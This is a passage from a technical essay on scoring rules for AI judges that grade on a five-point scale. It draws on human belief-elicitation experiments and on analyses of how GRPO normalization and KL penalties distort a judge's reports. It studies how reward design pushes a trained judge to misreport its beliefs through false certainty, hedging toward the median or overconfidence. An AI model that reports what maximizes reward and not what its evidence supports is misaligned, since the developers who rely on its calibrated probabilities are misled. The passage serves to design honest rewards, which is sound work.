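This is weak evidence for the RPS because kappa also penalizes large errors more heavily, so removing the predictions furthest from their labels should raise it. The experiment also can't be used to detect an improper rule. Galdran disliked that, when the middle grade is correct, the RPS scores (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) better than (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), and proposed a variant that reverses this. The variant had the best results on both datasets, but it amounts to squaring the average distance between the reported distribution and the label, which is improper. If a judge assigns equal probability to three grades, its expected penalty is 0.81 for reporting that honestly and 0.67 for claiming certainty of the middle grade.

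#### The case against the RPS

Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that a single result can't show which of two forecasts was better. Suppose one forecast gives a home win 100 percent and another gives it 90 percent. If the home team wins, the first looks perfect, but if the true chance was 90 percent, the second was right. Wheatcroft also shows that the ranked probability score (RPS) can favour a forecast that gave less probability to a certain outcome. If a home win is certain, the RPS is better for a forecast of 57 percent home win, 33 percent draw and 10 percent away win than for one of 60, 20 and 20 percent, because the first gives more probability to a draw, even though a draw can't occur.

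Wheatcroft then ran simulations in which one forecaster always knew the true probabilities and another gave slightly different ones. The more realistic simulation took its probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches. Wheatcroft measured how often each rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score. The logarithmic score generally did best. When the two forecasters' probabilities were very close, the Brier score came second and the RPS last. When they were further apart, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly.

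The logarithmic score's success was to be expected, because the forecaster with the better logarithmic score is the one who assigned the higher probability to the observed results. If one of two forecasters is perfect, and each is equally likely to be that one, no other method picks the wrong forecaster less often. Wheatcroft's simulations therefore give good reason to use the logarithmic score to find a perfect forecaster with little data. But trained judges are all imperfect, and Wheatcroft mostly leaves the question of which imperfect forecasts to favour for future work.

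Du argues for a local rule, which depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened. With three or more possible labels, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local rule. Du's main objection to the continuous RPS is that a forecast scores best when the outcome falls at its median, even if the forecast gave the median almost no probability.

The same effect occurs with the split belief. For an honest report, the RPS is 0.62 if the label is 4, the median, and 0.66 if it is 3, the least likely label. It is highest, at 1.14, if the label is 1, the most likely one. This counterintuitive result doesn't weaken the incentive to be honest, because the judge chooses the report and not the label.

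Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026) use the same property in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*. They build sets of plausible labels by including every label whose RPS is below a limit, which always produces an unbroken run around the median. If some doctors expect a melanoma patient to live less than a year and others expect more than five years, Haas and colleagues want the set to include everything in between. For the split belief, however, a limit of 0.9 gives the set 2, 3 and 4, which contains only 35 percent of the probability.

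#### Choosing a rule for a judge

Both sides of this dispute use strictly proper rules, so they disagree about which inaccurate reports should score better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that the choice of rule should depend on the application.

The choice of scoring rule for a judge should depend mainly on how people will use its reports. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper rule for a yes-or-no event can represent a mixture of simple decisions, each with its own ratio between the severity of the two possible mistakes. The Brier score gives every ratio equal weight, and the RPS applies the Brier score at every cut-off. The RPS therefore suits a developer who will keep or reject answers at some minimum score but doesn't yet know where that minimum will be or how serious each mistake will be.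 The logarithmic score is better when the probability of the exact label matters, or when the aim is to tell two very similar judges apart.

The RPS brings back the problem of spacing because it gives every cut-off equal weight, which treats every step on the scale as equally important. Du shows that changing the scale, for example by cubing wind speed to get wind power, can reverse the ranking of two forecasts under the continuous RPS but not under the logarithmic score.

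On a five-point scale, the proof of strict properness holds for any positive weights on the cut-offs. The weights only affect the penalty for inaccurate reports. With equal weights, moving 10 percentage points of probability from 1 to 2 adds a penalty of 0.0100, and moving 12 points from 4 to 5 adds 0.0144. Doubling the weight on the lowest cut-off raises the first penalty to 0.0200, making it the larger of the two, but the honest report is still best.

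### What properness assumes

Properness guarantees honesty only if the judge maximizes its expected score. Suppose a developer applies a pass mark to the RPS, giving a reward of 1 whenever the penalty is below 0.7. With the split belief, an honest report has a 27 percent chance of passing, because it passes only if the label is 3 or 4. Reporting 50 percent each for 4 and 5 raises that chance to 52 percent. The pass mark turns a strictly proper rule into a thresholded reward, with the same incentive to misreport. Another common adjustment, the skill score, measures a forecaster's average improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that it is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

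The proofs also assume that the report doesn't influence the label. If annotators see the judge's report and adopt any score it presents as certain, the judge can put 100 percent probability on a score of 3 for every answer and never receive a penalty. Annotators therefore need to choose their labels without seeing the report.

Finally, no other part of the reward may favour a report other than the honest one. A bonus for correct formatting does no harm if it doesn't depend on the probabilities. Adding another proper rule is also safe, because the honest report is a best report under both. But suppose a developer uses the Brier score and adds a bonus of half the probability the judge gave the label, hoping to encourage decisiveness. The best report for the split belief then becomes (0.375, 0.05, 0.025, 0.2125, 0.3375), which gives the three most likely labels more probability than the evidence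 supports and the other two less.

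## How people report when paid by such rules

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting honestly maximizes a person's expected score. To test whether people do report honestly, economists have paid them for their guesses in laboratory and online experiments. Some of these payments work like exact-match and band rewards, and others are proper scoring rules.

### Paying for a right or nearly right guess

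The simplest payment is a fixed prize for a correct guess. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) describes a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund in which people did sums in groups of four, then earned $1 for correctly guessing whether they had come first, second, third or fourth. This is an exact-match reward on a four-point ordered scale, so it rewards people for reporting the rank they think most likely. When Recalde and Vesterlund repeated the experiment with 263 people, women were 25.2 percent less likely than men to guess that they had come first.

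Danz and colleagues like this payment because it is easy to explain and a wrong guess earns nothing, so people can't give up some reward in the likely case for more in the unlikely one. But as with any exact-match reward, the answer doesn't show how sure the person is.

For quantities with many possible values, some experimenters pay a prize if the truth falls within a fixed distance of the guess. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, who used this payment in 2019, note that it elicits the midpoint of the fixed-width interval most likely to contain the truth, as a band reward does. They consider it easier to understand than a proper scoring rule. Danz and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to more complicated payments, but they don't test whether people's guesses match that midpoint.

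In *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, Schlag and van der Weele (2015) let the expert choose the interval's width as well. The expert earns nothing if the outcome falls outside the interval, and earns more for a narrower interval if it falls inside. On a five-point scale, suppose a correct interval earns 1 if it contains one label, 0.8 if it contains two, 0.6 if three, and so on. Under the split belief, (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31), naming only 1 earns 0.34 on average, naming 4 to 5 earns 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.416, and naming 3 to 5 earns 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348, so the best report is 4 to 5. An expert who was 90 percent sure of a 5 would name only 5, so the width gives some information about uncertainty, but the interval 4 to 5 does not show the 34 percent chance of a 1.

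Schlag and van der Weele report that the rule performs well in experiments and is robust to the expert's attitude to risk. For any given width, the payment is either a fixed amount or nothing, so even a very cautious expert does best by placing the interval where they think it is most likely to contain the outcome, and caution can only make the interval wider.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Risk aversion is a bigger problem for proper scoring rules that pay money. Suppose someone thinks an event has an 80 percent chance, and the payment is $1 minus the squared error. An honest report earns 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. A report of 50 percent earns 75 cents either way, which is less on average but safer. People in early experiments reported probabilities too close to 50 percent, and researchers came to attribute this to risk aversion.

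Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* addresses differing attitudes to risk by paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. A better score raises the chance of winning, not the size of the prize. Since there are only two possible payments, both cautious and adventurous people should want the highest overall chance of the better one, which they get by reporting honestly.

Danz and colleagues tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. They told each participant the probability that a red urn would be chosen instead of a blue one (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent) and then asked how likely red was. The correct answer was on the screen, so the researchers could count any other answer as false. A report of q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Each participant did this ten times and was told that the most accurate guess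 gave the best chance of winning.

The groups, of 59 or 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the payment:

| Information about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, true chance not 50% | Reports moved towards 50%, true chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
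| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Giving people information about an incentive to be honest therefore made them less honest. Another group of 60 started with no details, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their answers had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

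Slips of the mouse don't fully explain these false reports. The average false report in the group with full information was off by about 17 percentage points, and 40.6 percent of reports were off by more than five points when the true chance wasn't 50 percent.

#### Why information pulled reports to the middle

Danz and colleagues trace the effect to the payoffs. When the true chance of red is 80 percent, reporting 70 percent lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, and raises it from 36 to 51 percent if it is blue. The overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 percent. Some people can't easily combine the two cases and may notice that they gain 15 points in one and lose 5 in the other. Others may work out the overall chance and still give up one point for a better chance of winning if the urn is blue, the less likely case. One participant wrote that keeping both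 chances at 75 percent seemed the best way to make money.

Danz and colleagues used the calculator to help separate these causes. From a rough comparison of the groups, they attribute about 25 percent of the false reports away from 50 percent to trouble combining the chances, 37 percent to other features of the payoffs, and 38 percent to the task itself, such as confusion about the question. Attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, didn't predict who misreported.

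They also offered 162 people the same pairs of winning chances without asking about beliefs. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and misunderstanding a question about probability can't explain that. When red had a 20 percent chance, 50.6 percent chose a pair that corresponds to a report closer to the middle.

Their experiment closest to grading on a scale used the four ranks from the 2007 study. They asked 142 students for the probability of coming first, second, third and fourth, and paid them by the binarized rule. Among students who weren't given details of the payment rule, women put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed similarly. Among students who were given the details, the gap was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nobody knows what these students believed, so this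 isn't direct evidence of misreporting, but it is consistent with the shift toward the middle that appeared when the right answer was known. Such a shift can hide a difference between groups, since someone who saw only the reports made with payment details would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

### Replies and replications

The main challenge comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, a study by Healy and Kagel at Ohio State University. They had people answer alone and in pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages for signs that they believed one thing and reported another. They compared the binarized rule with a price list, in which each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance. The row where someone switches from the first option to the second shows the probability they assign to the event. Each method had 122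 participants, and another 63 got no payment details.

When the correct probability was 60 percent, 96.6 percent of individuals reported it under the binarized rule, 91.7 percent under the price list and 92.1 percent without details. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8, 91.5 and 93.7 percent, respectively. Of the 61 pairs using the binarized rule, 8 reported something other than a belief they had stated in the chat. On harder questions, most errors came from confusion, and nearly every pair gave a wrong answer to a problem with two pieces of evidence, however they were paid.

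Healy and Kagel suspect that the pull toward 50 percent came from the Pittsburgh screen, where people clicked on a slider and the payment information changed with every move. Their own participants typed a number. But their two easy probability questions had answers of 60 and 50 percent, which left little or no room to detect the pull. Danz and colleagues found that it was stronger at 20 and 80 percent than at 30 and 70.

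More surprisingly, most people reported honestly even under an improper rule. Healy and Kagel gave 60 people the linear rule, which favours false certainty, and again paid the score as a chance of the prize. When the true chance is 60 percent, an honest report wins the prize 52 percent of the time, and a report of 100 percent wins it 60 percent of the time. Yet 89.8 percent of individuals and all 30 pairs reported 60 percent. One participant clearly worked out that 100 was the best report, but on the first question went along with a partner who suggested 30 percent. Healy and Kagel conclude that people aren't very sensitive to incentives and seem to dislike lying. That may not hold for larger prizes or longer practice. Danz and colleagues also cite several older comparisons, including Palfrey and Wang (2009), in which proper rules did better than improper ones.

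Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull to the middle, which supports the original calculations but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment using the UK National Lottery but recruited only 8 of the 140 participants hoped for. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which paying by the binarized rule, despite its theoretical advantages, didn't always produce better data than asking without paying for accuracy.

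Incentives may not be the only cause of central reports. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people tended to report beliefs towards the centre of the range even when they understood that every value was equally likely. The researchers suggest that people may have an intrinsic bias towards the middle when reporting judgments in general.

### Forecasters who give both a number and a distribution

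In the experiments above, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had supplied it. Outside the laboratory, one way to check a single-number report is to compare it with the same person's stated probabilities. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, did this with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give point predictions of economic growth and inflation and also assign probabilities to ranges of values.

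Such a histogram limits where the mean and median can be, though it doesn't give their exact values. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to growth of 1 to 2 percent, 60 percent to growth of 2 to 3 percent, and 10 percent to growth of 3 to 4 percent. The median must lie between 2 and 3, and the mean between 1.8 and 2.8. A point prediction of 3.3 could be neither the median nor the mean, and it falls outside the most likely range.

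Most of the point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the mean, median or mode did. If carelessness alone explained the differences, they should have gone both ways about equally often. But the forecasters may not have been dishonest, because a point prediction can represent some other feature of the distribution, such as the value that growth has only a 30 percent chance of exceeding. If a judge outputs both a score and a distribution, its developer can likewise check whether the score matches the mode, median or mean of the judge's own probabilities.

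### A prize for the best forecaster

Forecasting tournaments usually add up each forecaster's proper scores and award the prize to the highest total. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls this design Simple Max and notes that it can reward predictions very different from what the forecaster believes. Although the score is still proper, the predictions that give a forecaster the best chance of finishing first may not be the ones that maximize their expected score.

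*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, here named Ana and Ben. Ana believes the event has an 80 percent chance, and Ben believes 90 percent. If both report honestly, Ben's report is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so Ana wins only if it doesn't, which she considers 20 percent likely. If she reports 95 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she considers 80 percent likely. Under the squared-error score, the exaggeration worsens her expected score by only 0.15² = 0.0225 points.

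Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyse forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, who may be honest or may also be competing. They find that such forecasters should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

A contest can also reward caution. Suppose one event remains, the leader is 0.1 points ahead, and the rival reports 50 percent. If the leader believes the event is 90 percent likely and says so, but it doesn't happen, the leader scores 0.19 to the rival's 0.75 and loses the prize. The leader can guarantee a win by also reporting 50 percent.

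People act on these incentives when the prize is worth the effort. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty the only best report if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. They propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50 percent chance of the prize, which rises or falls by half the difference between their scores. Against Ben's 90 percent, Ana expects to win 50.5 percent of the time by reporting her honest 80 percent and 49.4 percent by reporting 95 percent. Honesty is best again because Ana can't affect Ben's score, and subtracting something she can't affect doesn't change her best report. However,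 the better forecaster barely has an advantage on a single event. With many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The probability that this picks the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

### Which of these results apply to a trained judge

The contest example doesn't depend on human psychology, so it also applies to trained judges whenever a developer rewards only the winner. A developer who trains many judges and keeps the one with the best score on a small test set is running such a contest, and may select an overconfident judge that got lucky.

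The flat payoffs left room for other motives in people's reports. They also matter for judges, because many labels are needed to distinguish an honest report from a nearly honest one. In the urn experiment, when the chance is 80 percent, reporting it honestly earns one percentage point more on average than reporting 70 percent, but on a single draw it either gains 5 points or loses 15. The standard deviation of this difference is 8 points, so it takes about 250 draws for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

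Risk aversion shouldn't distort a trained judge's reports the way it distorts people's. Training that raises the average reward doesn't favor a safe reward over a risky one with the same average, so a developer doesn't need to reward a judge with lottery tickets. But a developer can introduce the same distortion by accident. If the reward is the square root of 1 minus the squared error, perhaps to make low rewards less extreme, the best report for an 80 percent belief is about 74 percent. With the square root, each extra bit of reward counts for less than the last, as extra money does for a risk-averse person.

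Misunderstood instructions are another human problem with no direct counterpart in a trained judge, because the reward changes the judge's outputs whether or not the prompt explains it. For the same reason, withholding the payment details, which worked well in Pittsburgh, can't stop a badly chosen reward from distorting a judge's reports. A developer also can't count on the reluctance to lie that kept Healy and Kagel's participants honest under the linear rule. If training succeeds in maximizing a linear reward, the judge will report 100 percent where its evidence supports 60.

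## What the training algorithm does to the incentive

Training adjusts the probability that a judge samples each score for an answer. Ordinary training removes information that these probabilities could carry about the judge's beliefs and that a single score can't express. For example, a judge could otherwise express a 40 percent belief in a score of 5 by giving the answer a 5 on 40 percent of its attempts. A common step in GRPO can also change which report is best.

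### Why repeated scores converge

Let π(r) be the probability that the judge gives score r to a particular answer, and let V(r) be the average reward for r under its belief. The judge's overall average reward is

π(1)V(1) + π(2)V(2) + π(3)V(3) + π(4)V(4) + π(5)V(5)

This sum is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point from a worse score to a better one adds the same amount however much has already moved. The sum is therefore largest when all the probability is on the best score, or on scores that tie for best. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

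A judge with the split belief (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31) that gets half credit for a one-point miss has average rewards of 0.380, 0.280, 0.205, 0.395 and 0.415 for scores 1 to 5. If it starts by giving every score equally often, it earns 0.335 on average, so training makes 1, 4 and 5 more likely and 2 and 3 less likely. Once its average reward passes 0.380, 1 becomes less likely, and once it passes 0.395, so does 4. Eventually it always answers 5, which earns 0.415. Sampling scores in proportion to its belief would earn 0.376.

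With exact match, the average reward is the sum of π(r)p(r) over r. This is the improper linear score applied to sampling probabilities instead of reported ones, so it rewards false certainty in the same way.

The speed of the collapse depends on how often the judge gives each score at the start of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the push on each outcome equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. When two scores are equally good, the one the judge already gives more often therefore moves faster, and a small lead tends to grow.

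After the collapse, neither repeated sampling nor the probabilities of the score digits distinguish this judge from one that is certain of a 5. The judge may still have the evidence behind its belief, but its scores don't reveal that evidence.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, recorded this narrowing in a judge that rates image quality from 1 to 5. During GRPO training, they had the judge repeatedly rate 20 images from each of four collections and measured the standard deviation of each image's ratings. The average standard deviation fell steadily in all four collections. They interpret this as the model becoming more confident, but the linear incentive would narrow the ratings even if the model learned nothing about the images, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations. Their reward is also unusual because it compares images with each other and takes the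 spread of the sampled ratings into account. When the ratings vary less, a correct comparison looks more decisive and receives a higher reward.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many trainers subtract a penalty that grows as the judge's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, π_ref. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[π(r)/π_ref(r)] over the judge's own outputs. The trainer chooses β. The objective becomes

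Σ π(r)V(r) − β Σ π(r) ln[π(r)/π_ref(r)]

To find its maximum, define π*(r) = π_ref(r) exp(V(r)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this turns the objective into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*. So the optimum is

π(r) ∝ π_ref(r) · exp(V(r)/β)

where V(r) is E[R(r, Y)], the expected reward for report r when the label Y follows the judge's belief.

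With a starting model that uses all five scores equally, the results for the split belief are:

| Reward and penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit, β = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Half credit, β = 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Half credit, β = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Exact match, β = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
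| The belief itself | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The frequencies in the first row differ from the judge's probabilities. The judge reports 4 more often than 1, although the evidence makes 1 more likely than 4 by 13 percentage points. The frequencies also change with β and with the reward while the evidence stays the same. Someone who sampled the judge a hundred times could easily mistake them for its probabilities, because the row looks a lot like a belief with two peaks and little in the middle.

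The starting model matters as much. If it scores 60 percent of answers as 3 and gives each other score 10 percent of the time, the first row becomes (0.20, 0.07, 0.21, 0.23, 0.28). The judge now answers 3 about a fifth of the time, although that label has a 6 percent chance given its evidence.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be tiny. At β = 0.01, the judge would answer 3 less than once in a billion attempts.

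In principle, someone could recover the judge's belief from these frequencies. With an exact-match reward, V(r) = p(r), so p(r) equals β ln[π(r)/π_ref(r)] plus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This requires knowing π_ref for that particular answer and assuming training reached the optimum exactly.

The formula also depends on the form of the penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence has a different gradient from the divergence itself. At the point where training stops changing the model, the penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Their result implies that, for centred rewards and a large group, π(r) is proportional to π_ref(r)/(c − V(r)), with c set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the first row's example, that gives (0.22, 0.10, 0.07, 0.26, 0.35),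 which isn't the belief either.

### How GRPO computes an advantage

GRPO turns the rewards of G gradings of one answer into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each grading. For the grading with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the earlier *FairJudge* example, the five rewards were 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 1.2 and their standard deviation is 0.75, so the advantages are about −1.6, −0.27, 1.07, 1.07 and −0.27.

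Subtracting the mean reward doesn't affect the incentive. The difference r_i − mean equals (1 − 1/G) times the difference between r_i and the mean of the other rewards. The other gradings were sampled independently, so their mean can't systematically favour any score for grading i. Subtracting the mean therefore only scales the average update by 1 − 1/G, which makes it slightly smaller.

Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the standard deviation depends on the label. The sampled scores earn very different rewards for some labels and nearly equal rewards for others. The division gives both kinds of label similar weight, so it removes information about how much each mistake reduces the reward.

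### How division turns an average into a vote

The effect is easiest to derive when training has narrowed the judge to two scores. Suppose it gives either a 3 or a 4 under the split belief, the reward is minus the squared error, and GRPO compares the whole group with a single label. If half the group are 3s and half are 4s, the reward gaps are:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
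| Probability | 34% | 8% | 6% | 21% | 31% |
| Reward for 3 minus reward for 4 | +5 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| The same gap after division | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Before division by the standard deviation, a report of 3 gets an average reward 0.86 higher than a report of 4, and 3 is the best report under squared error. Two rewards that are d apart have a standard deviation proportional to d, so division makes every gap the same size and preserves only its sign. The reward is higher for 3 on labels with a total probability of 48 percent and higher for 4 on the other 52 percent, so training moves the judge towards 4.

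In general, if a fraction f of the group gives one of the two scores, the gap between their rewards after dividing by the group's standard deviation is ±1/√[f(1 − f)]. The sampled fraction doesn't depend on the label, so it affects the size of the average update but not its direction. The average update therefore favors the score that wins a majority vote over labels, weighted by their probabilities.

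For any reward that falls as the error grows, the median never loses such a vote. Every label at or below the median is closer to the median than to any higher score, and those labels together have at least half of the probability, so the median earns the larger reward at least half the time. The same argument applies to any lower score, using the labels at or above the median. Squared error, which normally elicits the rounded mean, therefore elicits the median, as absolute error does.

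Division also changes the effect of stepped partial credit. In a vote between two neighbouring scores, the size of the credit for a near miss doesn't matter, so any credit between 0 and 1 acts like half credit. Consider the answer with the missing warning, where the belief is (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40), and suppose the trainer gives only 0.1 for a one-point miss. Before division, a 5 earns 0.425 on average and a 4 earns 0.31. After division, the 4 wins the vote, because it earns more when the label is 3 or 4, which has a 45 percent chance, while the 5 earns more when the label is 5, which has a 40 percent chance. Keeping partial credit small therefore no longer prevents hedging. Exact-match and band rewards don't have this problem with two scores, because their non-zero gaps are already all the same size.

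#### What the derivation assumes

The derivation leaves out the KL penalty and GRPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update. It also assumes that every grading in a group is scored against the same label, and that labels vary across similar answers as the belief predicts. If each grading had an independently drawn label, the standard deviation of the rewards would be about the same from one large group to the next, and dividing by it would only rescale the update. Vojnovic and Yun's large-group analysis, which uses the expected reward of each output, fits that case.

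The restriction to two scores matters more. When all five scores are equally common and the group is large, the average advantage under squared error is 0.47 for a 3 and 0.29 for a 4, so training initially favours the 3. It favours the 4 only after the other scores have become rare. In groups of two, however, the vote applies from the start, because any pair of gradings contains at most two scores. Vojnovic and Yun note that the advantage in a group of two keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as do Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

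With more than two possible scores and a large group, division can prevent a complete collapse onto one score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, division makes GRPO increase the arcsine of the square root of the success rate instead of the success rate. For a judge under exact match, the success rate when the label is y is π(y), so training increases the sum of p(y) arcsin √π(y). For the split belief, that sum is largest at about (0.60, 0.01, 0.01, 0.10, 0.27). The judge still gives a variety of scores, but their frequencies don't match its belief. With groups of two, the same reward still makes the judge collapse completely onto a score of 1.

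### Overconfidence in yes-or-no forecasts

The first problem in this section should not affect a judge that reports probabilities. If the reward is strictly proper, the judge's best report is its belief, so a judge that collapses onto one report gives the same honest distribution every time. Division can still undermine the incentive to report honestly.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance, and the judge reports either 70 or 80 percent under the logarithmic score. Reporting 80 scores 0.13 higher if the event happens and 0.41 lower if it doesn't, so the honest report is better by 0.03 on average. After division, the gain and the loss are the same size, so 80 beats 70 because the event is more likely to happen than not. For the same reason, 90 beats 80, and 99 beats 90. This holds for any strictly proper yes-or-no score, because a higher reported probability always scores higher when the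 event happens.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in training. They rewarded each model with the logarithm of the probability it gave the observed outcome, and compared GRPO with two other algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other samples. Unlike GRPO, neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

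Their synthetic test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". The model was just a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing one of 99 answers, from 1 to 99 percent. In the second test, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from CRISPR experiments, which change the activity of individual genes. The model had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and the test used genes it hadn't seen suppressed in training. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies:

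| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the synthetic test, GRPO trained the model to predict 99 percent for categories with a true rate above one half and 1 percent for the rest, as the vote implies. Accuracy hardly differs between algorithms because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a prediction falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

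The GRPO model's reward on CRISPR validation data started falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training it to see what it converged to, and tested it at the same step as the others. Its CRISPR figure therefore reflects the result of continued training more than what a careful developer would deploy. Clipping wasn't responsible for GRPO's result, since the synthetic results were nearly the same with and without it.

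For larger groups, they explain the bias by weights instead of votes. Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group weights the "yes" case by roughly 1/σ₁ and the "no" case by roughly 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical spreads for each outcome. Once the predictions cluster above 50 percent, the rewards vary more when the answer is "no", because the logarithmic penalty is steep there. The "no" case then gets less weight, so training favors confident predictions, and the next round of predictions is even more confident. They also calculated advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias, but didn't train a model with that score.

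### Several possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend this analysis to more than two outcomes. ALPHABET trains a language model to search dated news articles and report probabilities for events that haven't been resolved yet. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of the score across the model's sampled reports if outcome k happens. Their Proposition 2 states that in a large group, each normalized update pushes the report towards a tilted distribution

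q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where q is the honest distribution and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The tilted distribution equals the honest one only if all the σ_k are equal.

If a judge with the split belief had a spread for label 1 that was twice the spread for the other labels, the target would be about (0.20, 0.10, 0.07, 0.25, 0.37). Label 1 would drop from most likely to third, even though the evidence is unchanged and the underlying score is strictly proper.

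Unlike in the yes-or-no case, the tilt doesn't always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that it sharpens the distribution if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise it can flatten the distribution or move probability between outcomes. Training also doesn't necessarily end at q̃, because the spreads change as the model does. The proof also assumes that all the reports in a group are based on the same evidence, but ALPHABET's samples may each retrieve different articles.

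For the experiment, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without division. They did this once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score, then tested each version on 3,188 forecasts about later events:

| Training reward | Division | Brier penalty | Average log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
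| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier penalty on these events was 0.731. Training without division lowered the penalty, while training with division raised it slightly.

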